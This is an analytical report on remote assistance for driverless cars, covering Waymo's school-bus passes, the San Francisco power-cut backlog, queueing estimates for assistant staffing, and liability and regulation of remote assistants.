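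2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The ADS sent a request that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same.

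There was no crash. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus apparently had someone at the wheel, so drivers at the scene also ignored or misread the signals.

The preliminary account does not explain why the assistant answered "No". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Senator Markey's staff asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. It seems unlikely that either a missing licence or a slow connection explains the answer. The assistant was in Michigan, and the staff's complaint about licences concerned Waymo's workers in the Philippines. The stop arms were out before the car sent its question and still out when it drove past, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them.

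The passing traffic may be a better explanation. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that this traffic prompted the car to ask. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but the link is plausible because a stream of cars going past a school bus suggests that its signals are off. The assistant may also have concluded that they were off. The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so a bare "No" doesn't show which the assistant was denying.

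### The school-bus investigations

Federal regulators had been investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses since 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta that prompted the inquiry. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along the other side of the bus.

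By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district's lawyers complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during the school run, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to Shepardson.

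Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and move it off. The fix prioritizes staying stopped while the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

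Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five cars in the district's complaint may not have received it yet. That doesn't explain why a car passed a school bus on 1 December, after the installation had ended. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district says the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before the car went by. Waymo also tested two cars for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers, supplied by a school district. A district official said two or three more violations followed, according to a trade article in testimony to the Oregon Legislature.

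The Austin district had counted 23 passes by the time the NTSB opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). The count had risen by four in nine weeks, some of which were school holidays, so the passes had become less frequent but had not stopped.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

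The query does not establish that the fix failed. The fact that most of the counted incidents came after the fix also doesn't mean that the cars got worse, because the period after it lasted nearly a year, while the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before it. A rate would settle the matter, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that the total is hidden.

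It is also hard to say how Waymo compares with human drivers, who often pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the Austin district, apparently per year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would account for about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8 per cent of the total. Waymo's record would be worse than human drivers' only if its cars make up less than 0.8 per cent of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's cars do perhaps ten times worse than people.

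### Which passes involved a remote assistant?

The NTSB has confirmed a remote assistant's role in the 12 January pass. Published accounts of the other passes contain little or no information about remote assistance.

| Date | What happened | Known role of a remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car drove around the front of a bus in Atlanta | None stated |
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo received 12 citations that it later linked to the recalled software | None stated; Waymo blamed the software |
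| 1 December 2025 | A car in Austin passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute | None stated |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin stopped, asked about the bus, and passed it | Answered "No" |
| 14 January 2026 | A car in Austin passed a bus on a special-needs route | None stated |

The series as a whole is not evidence against remote assistance, because the fault that Waymo describes could occur without human error if the ADS decided by itself to move off. But a remote assistant may have been involved in other passes without this being made public. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the criteria that the ADS or a remote assistant uses to decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during the incidents, and for documents on how Waymo changes the screen that its assistants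 use.

### What the onboard check can catch

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' promise that the ADS will ignore dangerous advice. Whether it does depends on what the companies promised. McNamara wrote that Waymo designed its ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions and tests this with every software release. Sensors can detect an object in a suggested path, so the onboard check should reject that path however confident the assistant is.

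In Austin, though, the assistant answered a question of fact, and the ADS then drove past the bus. The car hit nothing, so the way past was presumably clear and a collision check would not have blocked the maneuver. The check may have worked as Waymo intended even though the car broke the law. Waymo made a similar distinction in its recall report on the autumn incidents, accepting that driving past a stopped school bus may increase the risk of a collision but adding that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had remained fully functional.

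To catch a false "No", the ADS needs other evidence that the signals are on. It sent the request because its own evidence was inconclusive, so if it then relies on the answer, it has no other way to detect the mistake. The November fix may not help either, because Waymo describes it as keeping a car stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the assistant had just told the car that this bus's signals were off.

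The ADS could not rely on collision avoidance as a backup, because drivers have to stop for a school bus partly to protect children they cannot see. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her. Waymo said that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The braking probably made the collision much less serious but did not prevent it. A child who steps out from in front of a school bus gives a passing car just as little warning.

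Koopman had argued before the Austin case that the industry was wrong to describe advice as harmless. His test is whether the remote person's decision can hurt somebody, regardless of what controls that person has. In his hypothetical example, a badly trained assistant mistakes a pedestrian at night for a shadow and tells the car to go. A commenter on his post objected that a car fit for public roads should never miss an obstacle directly in front of it, whatever the advice. The commenter suggested that advice might override the car's "comfort driving rules" but not its core rules against collisions.

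This is a good defence against Koopman's example, as long as the collision software works. Koopman points out that a Cruise car once hit a city bus that its laser sensors had detected, apparently because software that relied on the cameras overrode their data. But the reader's distinction leaves out the rule that mattered in Austin, which is to stop for school buses. That rule isn't about comfort, and a car can break it without being on course to hit anyone. The same is true of the rules about stopping for red lights and a police officer's raised palm.

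### The red light of January 2024

Koopman, citing a Forbes article, also describes a wrong answer from two years before the Austin case. In January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light because a remote assistant had given it an incorrect command. A moped rider crossing on green fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. There were no reports of injuries.

The onboard check should detect a moped, and Koopman does not say that the car touched this one. But a car can make somebody fall without touching them. To prevent that, the check would have to predict whether other people will need to brake or swerve, as well as whether the car will hit anything.

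Koopman doesn't make clear why the car needed help with the light. If its cameras showed that the light was red, comparing the command with the image would have exposed the error. If the light was blocked or hard to read, the ADS depended on the assistant for the information it lacked, as in Austin.

The onboard check would miss some bad advice because the ADS has already misinterpreted what happened. Koopman imagines a version of Cruise's pedestrian crash in which the car waits for instructions and a remote assistant tells it that it may pull to the side. The ADS would have accepted this bad advice, since the real car made the same mistake of pulling over without being told to.

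### How to stop one answer from moving the car

The simplest precaution is to keep the cautious default. An ADS that has stopped for what may be an active school bus could stay there until the stop arms fold in or the bus drives away, whatever the assistant says. The delay is usually short, because most children get on or off within a minute or so. If the situation doesn't end by itself, for example because the bus has broken down with its stop arms out, somebody must be able to release the car. When many cars are waiting at once, there may not be enough people to do so quickly. The ADS also has to identify the cautious action correctly, which Cruise's car failed to do.

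A less rigid approach is to weigh the answer against the evidence on board. Suppose that the ADS puts the chance that the signals are on at 70 per cent. Suppose also that assistants wrongly answer "No" in 1 per cent of cases when the signals are on, and correctly answer "No" in 99 per cent of cases when they are off. These numbers are invented. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

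(0.7 × 0.01) ÷ (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 2.3 per cent

The assistant's answer has greatly reduced the chance that the school bus is active, but perhaps not by enough for the car to go. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for an inactive one, the car should go only when that chance is below about 0.1 per cent. At 2.3 per cent, it should wait. If the chance had started at 99 per cent, a single "No" would have lowered it only to 50 per cent.

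This works only if the software's probabilities are roughly right, and in an unusual scene they may not be. But the calculation shows that a company should treat the two answers differently. One person's "Yes" is enough to keep the car still, since a mistake causes only a short delay. A "No" that contradicts what the car has detected should lead to another look before the car moves.

A second person could take that look. With the same numbers, a second "No" from somebody whose mistakes are independent of the first person's would reduce the chance to about 0.02 per cent, and the car could go. But both people watch the same video. If the second assistant repeats the first one's mistake in 30 per cent of cases, the chance falls only to 0.7 per cent, which is still seven times too high. The company should therefore hide the first answer from the second person, and could also word the question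 differently or offer another camera view. In Austin, an assistant asked what the bus was doing might have looked for the stop arms.

Asking two people doubles the work, so it makes sense only for a few questions where a wrong answer could put the car in front of a child or cross traffic. Waymo already reserves its more complex work for a senior team. A question about school-bus signals looks simple, which may be why one person's answer was enough to move the car.

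### Why nobody outside knows the total

Markey asked all seven companies to list every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, and none of them described one.

- **Aurora** repeated that its assistants only advise and that the ADS stays in control.
- **May Mobility** referred him to NHTSA's public crash reports and called the details confidential.
- **Motional** said that it had had no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a causal or contributory role.
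- **Nuro** reported no at-fault incidents, and said that publishing the details he wanted could create security risks or reveal confidential information.
- **Tesla** left the question out of its numbered answers and cited trade secrets.
- **Waymo** called the information confidential, and said that disclosure would help competitors and create a national security risk.
- **Zoox** said that its crash reports, which it does not ask NHTSA to redact, would mention any role that its assistants had played.

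McNamara's letter does not mention the Austin incident, though it is dated 17 February 2026, five weeks after the incident and more than three weeks after the NTSB opened its inquiry. The wrong answer about the school bus does not seem to be a trade secret, though there are reasonable grounds for keeping some operating details from competitors.

Motional's reply is the clearest of the seven, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A car can illegally pass a school bus without causing a crash, and if nobody is in the road, the company might not call it a near miss either, so a pass like the one in Austin might not have counted. According to Markey's staff, Motional's cars also typically have a human supervisor on board, who may correct a mistake before it matters.

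The crash reports that May Mobility and Zoox mention also leave out wrong answers that don't lead to a crash. Most of the known school-bus passes come from Austin because, as Koopman points out, buses there have cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car. Even the bus cameras can't record the ADS's question or the assistant's reply. One such exchange became known only through a federal investigation.

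Waymo measures its assistants' correctness, so it must have some record of how often they are wrong. It also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that its staff could have handled better and turns them into training simulations. These measures are sensible, but retraining one assistant does not improve a badly worded question or a poor camera view. Waymo also measures how long its assistants take, and Motional measures how quickly requests are resolved. Timing assistants is understandable when passengers are waiting, but it could discourage an assistant from rewinding the video to check.

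Wrong answers may also affect later trips. Wempe wrote that paths reviewed by Motional's assistants can become "high-confidence training data" for the software. If an assistant approves a bad path and nobody notices, the ADS may learn to drive that way without requesting help.

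## How many cars can one person help?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. How many cars one assistant can help depends on how often the cars ask for help, how long each request takes, and whether the requests come at different times. An assistant who can cover dozens of cars on an ordinary day may be unable to keep up with a dozen when the same event confuses all of them.

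### What Waymo's figures imply

Waymo published the staffing figure alongside two others: its cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week (70 × 168). This gives three ratios:

- 3,000 cars ÷ 70 assistants = about 43 cars per assistant
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 hours = about 340 miles per hour of an assistant's time
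- 11,760 hours × 60 ÷ 400,000 trips = about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per trip

The average trip must get less than 1.8 minutes of help, and may get far less. The 70 include the event response team, which also has work other than answering cars, and everyone presumably spends some time waiting for the next request.

These figures are not enough to work out how often the cars ask for help. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without pause could answer one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would answer one every 28 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Waymo has published.

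Waymo's figure of 70 is the number of assistants on duty at one time. If each works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs almost 300 people to keep 70 on duty around the clock. Some accounts, such as the one in The Voice of San Francisco, mistakenly give 70 as the size of the whole team.

Waymo has grown since then. It told California's regulator in early 2026 that it was giving more than 450,000 paid trips a week, which lowers the ceiling to about 1.6 minutes if the staffing was the same. The recall that Miller reported in June covered nearly 4,000 cars, or 57 for each of 70 assistants. That ratio is probably too high, because Waymo may have hired more assistants since February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by 1 September Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas but not disclosing its exact fleet sizes.

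### What the other companies disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies how often their remote assistants help, and his office reported that all seven withheld the figure. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility said that its rate changes continually and that companies' numbers are not comparable. It has a point, because a company whose cars ask early, then often resolve the question themselves, will count more requests than one whose cars ask only when stuck. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking for a narrower figure, such as the number of answers from a person per thousand miles.

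Markey also asked for the ratio of assistants to vehicles. None of the companies stated one, and Waymo called its ratio confidential in the same letter that gave the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty. The letters contain only a few other details about staffing:

| Company | Remote assistants | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Two US sites, no number | 12 hours, day or night |
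| May Mobility | "A relatively small number" at one US site | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | One US site, no number | Not described |
| Nuro | US sites, no number | Not described |
| Tesla | Two US sites, no number | Typically 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty across four sites in the US and the Philippines | Typically 9 hours |
| Zoox | Several US sites, no number | Not described |

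Shift length affects how many cars a person can help, because someone in the eleventh hour of a night shift is likely to be slower and less careful than in the first. May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo lets tired assistants log out at any time, and the system passes their work to others.

Zoox gave the most useful answer on staffing, although it contains no numbers. Nalevanko wrote that the company monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. If they are too busy, it brings in more staff, moves sessions to another centre, or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Limiting the fleet to what the assistants can handle is sensible, but taking cars out of service does not immediately help cars already waiting at a junction.

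### Why companies pool their assistants

Waymo's assistants work from a common pool, so nobody has a fixed group of 43 cars. Pooling greatly reduces how long a car has to wait. Suppose that a request takes 30 seconds on average, so that 70 assistants can clear 140 a minute. If each assistant looked after a separate group of cars, the average wait before somebody picked up a request would be:

wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

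With 120 requests a minute across the fleet, each assistant would be busy 86 per cent of the time, and the average wait would be three minutes (30 × 0.857 ÷ 0.143 = 180 seconds). Cars would queue for one assistant while another was idle. In a common pool, whoever is free takes the next request, and the average wait falls to less than half a second.

| Requests a minute | Share of time busy | Average wait, separate groups | Average wait, common pool |
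|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 1 min 15 s | Almost none |
| 120 | 86% | 3 min | 0.4 s |
| 135 | 96% | 13 min 30 s | 8 s |

These request rates are invented. The calculation uses standard queueing formulas, which assume that requests arrive independently and that some take much longer than others. Real pools will do slightly worse because Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that type, and only a few people may be able to take a difficult request.

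The time each request takes matters as much as the number of staff. Beginners in the German simulator test took about 50 seconds to accept and resolve a request, and at that speed 70 assistants would clear only 84 requests a minute. Giving each assistant several cars at once would not easily make up the shortfall, as the missed requests in the roadworks experiment showed.

### When many cars ask at once

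A shared pool of human helpers relies on most cars having no problem at any given moment. This is usually a safe assumption because a double-parked van in Phoenix and an odd set of cones in Atlanta are unrelated. But a power cut, an earthquake or a large public event can give hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

Suppose that 70 assistants still clear 140 requests a minute, and that 1,000 cars start asking for help after every two minutes of driving. At first, 500 requests arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 360 a minute. The growth then slows, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another request. It stops when the cars that are still moving send only 140 requests a minute:

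- 280 cars are driving (140 requests a minute × 2 minutes)
- 720 cars are stopped, either waiting or getting help
- each request takes about 5.1 minutes to clear (720 ÷ 140)

Nearly three-quarters of the fleet is therefore standing still, even though nothing is wrong with the cars and every assistant is working at full speed. Preventing the queue would take about 200 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Even if each car requested help half as often, 440 cars would still be stopped. The best solution is to use one answer for all the cars that have the same question.

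### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers at already congested junctions.

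Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that the cars also handled the early stages of this one. The Voice of San Francisco reported that more and more cars sent requests for help as the outage continued into the evening, and the remote staff fell behind.

At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It later released three figures voluntarily, which appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency:

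- 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m.
- They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or nearly twice per car.
- In 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on without anybody coming to retrieve it.

The remaining 4 per cent is about 64 stops. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Its summary also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

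Waymo has not disclosed how long the cars waited beyond the two-minute threshold, so the average delay is unknown. The number of stops due to remote assistance is also unclear. Waymo noted in its filing that without an expert reviewing each stop, it cannot always be certain that the car needed the help it received. Some cars may have just been stuck in traffic.

The ratio of cars to assistants is a poor guide in an emergency. If 70 assistants were on duty that evening and had ignored every other city, each would have had about 12 cars in the outage area, far fewer than the average of 43, yet the staff could not keep up.

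### Overloaded staff or a broken connection?

Another explanation for the stalled cars, reported in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, is that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

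The difference matters because more staff would shorten a backlog but could not help a car with no signal. Waymo's explanation seems more likely to account for most of the stops. A backlog can form only if requests reach the staff, and the company would probably rather have blamed the phone network than admit that its staff were overwhelmed. But both problems may have occurred, since a long power cut can also affect mobile masts.

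Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This is partly right, because Waymo could have planned for the surge or suspended its service sooner. It suspended service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters went to the substation. But the rule that made each car request confirmation at a dark junction was also a design decision. The rule is prudent for one car and becomes a problem only when hundreds of cars follow it on the same evening.

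### What the stopped cars blocked

The SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was considerably higher, since its staff were too busy to write everything down. In seven of the incidents, cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars already on the road still had to finish their trips or find somewhere to park.

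The filing describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

- **The substation.** The first crew found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to let other units in.
- **Natoma Street.** A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. City staff rang Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
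- **Grant Avenue.** A car blocked a unit on its way to a working fire. The city had told driverless car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual, though most of these had nothing to do with driverless cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

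At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed answers to hotline calls as well as to the cars. The event response team, which deals with the police, is part of the same group of about 70. Firefighters who wanted a car moved may therefore have been competing for staff with cars that needed help to tell whether a traffic light was out. A separate hotline team would avoid this, but its members would have to wait for calls that rarely come. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

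According to the filing, firefighters first walk up to the car and try to direct it with hand signals, rather than starting with the hotline. If the car does not respond, they try to reach the company through its outside speaker and microphone. If nobody can move the car remotely, the company may release it to the firefighters, who drive it away. A car that understood the hand signals would save them the other steps. This ability is most valuable in these situations because the remote staff may have no time to interpret the gestures themselves.

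### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change was to let the company message the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that a car at a dark signal does not need a remote assistant, as Jain told city supervisors in March (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A few people can now confirm the outage for every car at once.

This should work well for the simplest part of the problem, but a message about the outage does not cover what is happening at a particular junction. Waymo's account mentions that police had to manage some intersections by hand that evening. A car that has only the outage message may treat such a junction as a four-way stop when an officer is holding its lane back. It has to detect the officer and either interpret the officer's signals or request help. A mistake in the message would also reach every car at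 once, whereas a single assistant's wrong answer affects only one.

Waymo also said it had trained its hotline staff further and introduced a form of triage, which ranks problems by urgency. Triage doesn't let staff clear more requests, but it could put a car outside a fire station ahead of one in a quiet side street. The company would not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies. Similarly, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The queueing example suggests that relying on extra staff alone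 would be expensive, but they would still be needed for questions that a fleet-wide message cannot answer. Mahmood also objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines, but their distance is probably an advantage in a local disaster, because an earthquake in California would not stop them from working.

### The jams of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, after a firework display at the Golden Gate Bridge. More people came than the city expected, and many drove. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in and around the Presidio, a park next to the bridge. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks took them away.

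A disabled Waymo blocked a line of other Waymos at the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, and they waited behind it instead of driving around it (SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026)). A resident saw a queue of ordinary cars stretching far into the Presidio. Their drivers slowly realised that the Waymos were not going to move, and overtook them one by one. Each driver worked out that the vehicle in front had broken down and was not waiting in traffic, which the driverless cars had failed to do.

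A remote assistant could probably have made the same judgement at a glance and suggested a way past. The news reports do not say whether the cars asked for help, what they asked, or how long they waited for an answer. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* mentions a driver who spent two hours in the traffic, but not how long any Waymo was stopped. So the jam may have had the same cause as the one in December, or the cars' software may have classified it as an ordinary queue with high confidence.

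It is also hard to say how much of the jam was Waymo's fault. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. In a letter to the city, Uber blamed Waymo for several key obstructions (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*), but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. The same article also lists the number of cars among the causes. Traffic would have been bad even without driverless cars, but a line of stationary ones presumably made it worse.

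The message that Waymo developed after the power cut would have been little use that night, because the problem was a crowd, not dark traffic lights. More remote assistants might have helped the cars waiting behind another Waymo. For those with flat batteries, Waymo needed tow trucks, and enough warning to send the cars back to charge before the roads filled up.

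## Who is responsible for the advice?

Companies that use remote assistance say that the automated driving system is the only driver and that the remote worker just advises it. Koopman thinks that anyone whose input to a robotaxi directly causes a crash is a driver, whatever the company calls the job. The dispute matters because traffic law places many of its duties on drivers, who must have a licence, be sober, and answer for what happens on the road.

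### Who drives when a person says "go"?

Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out. It sends a remote assistant a request to proceed, the assistant approves it, and the car enters the junction and hits somebody.

The companies say that the assistant only supplied information, and that the ADS compared the answer with what its sensors detected, could have rejected it, chose when to move, and did the steering and braking. This is convincing if the car hit a cyclist in plain view, because the assistant could not brake and may already have been helping another car.

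This argument is less convincing if a police officer was holding back the car's lane and the assistant didn't notice him. The ADS requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene, and it would have stayed where it was without an answer. The assistant effectively decided that the car should enter the junction. Koopman makes the same point about the Waymo car that ran a red light in San Francisco after an assistant told it the light was green. Whoever decides to enter a junction on red is usually considered the driver and is blamed if somebody is hurt.

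At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo testified that its vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task and that a remote assistant's guidance is "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replied that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. He added that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. The comparison leaves out the ADS's onboard check of the assistant's guidance, since a car doesn't normally assess whether pressing the pedal is a good idea. But it fits the case of the overlooked officer fairly well, because the ADS had little to check the assistant's answer against.

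Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car may drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. At Level 2, a person has to supervise the automation constantly and step in when it makes a mistake. A remote assistant can't do that, yet the Level 2 label would make the assistant answerable for the cyclist as well as the officer, which seems to go too far. Koopman doubts that roads would become safer if companies could blame crashes on "semi-disposable remote assistants", and he describes a spectrum of roles between driving and assisting.

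It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party could have known and prevented. The assistant should be responsible for a careless reading of the scene, and the software's developer for anything the sensors could have checked. The company should also be responsible for how it set up the exchange, including the wording of the question and the decision to let the car move on the basis of one answer. Koopman found the phrase "The car is responsible" on Waymo's help pages, but this doesn't settle who is responsible, because a car is not a legal person.

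An injured cyclist would probably claim against the company whether or not the remote assistant counts as a driver, since the company runs the service and either employs the assistant or hires the firm that does. That classification therefore matters less for who pays than for who needs a licence and where that person may work.

### No federal standard

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its report in March 2026. Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also promised a bill on where assistants may work, how they qualify, how much latency is acceptable and what companies have to report. The bill does not seem to have appeared by early October.

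Zoox is a partial exception. Nalevanko wrote that the company operates under a federal demonstration exemption, which expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements for it. The road safety regulator can therefore attach conditions to remote assistance when a company needs its permission for an unusual vehicle, but companies that use conventional cars don't need that permission.

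Other bills in Congress deal with related problems. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Stoppage figures would help to show when a car waited too long for an answer, but they would not capture a wrong answer that leads a car to proceed, like the one in Austin. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to standardise how companies respond when their vehicles encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). A broader transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains a first federal framework for driverless trucks, as CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* reports.

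### California separates assistants from drivers

Of the American rules described here, California's go furthest. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations that include qualifications and training for both remote drivers and remote assistants. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. An officer who sees a car run a red light therefore doesn't have to find out whether the software or an assistant made the mistake.

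The definitions in those regulations follow the industry's. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department aligned its descriptions of both remote jobs with J3016 after companies objected to the drafts. Keeping the vocabulary consistent is reasonable, but the state thereby adopted a distinction Koopman considers misleading.

The distinction became more important on 30 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1246 into law. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the text. From 1 July 2028, a remote driver must be in the United States and hold a driving licence valid in California. The law does not require this of a remote assistant, whom it defines as someone who can give a vehicle information, advice or revised goals. Telling a waiting car that it may go appears to fit that definition, so the law does not stop Waymo from having people in the Philippines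 answer the question.

When the state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, the Office of Senator Cortese announced that it would cover remote assistants as well as remote drivers. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated the two alike despite "vast differences" in their tasks. The findings that open the final text still declare that anyone "providing remote input" to an operating vehicle must be in the United States, to reduce latency, but the binding clause mentions only remote drivers.

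The objection has some merit, because someone who steers a car over a video link needs a fast connection, unlike someone who identifies a closed lane. But it gives less reason to exempt assistants from a test of local traffic rules, because a person can answer within a second and still not know when drivers must stop for a school bus.

### What companies owe emergency services

Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law has required companies with driverless cars to run a telephone line for emergency officials. According to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), officials must be able to reach a remote person within 30 seconds, either on that line or through a voice device on the car. During the San Francisco power cut a little over six months before this requirement took effect, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes.

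The remote person must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Emergency officials can also send a company a message marking an area its cars should leave or avoid, and the company must pass this on to its fleet within two minutes. Heavy freight trucks are exempt from the voice device rule, but their operators still need the telephone line.

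These duties do not fit well with a system based on advice. If a firefighter wants a car to reverse over a hose and the ADS does not do it, the remote assistant cannot make the car move. The company may still comply by releasing the car to the firefighter, since the law lists the three abilities as alternatives. The same law requires companies to monitor the status of every car continuously, whereas McNamara told Markey that Waymo's remote assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles. Both can be true, because somebody at the company has to know that a car has stopped on Grant Avenue, but this is much less demanding than watching the street around it.

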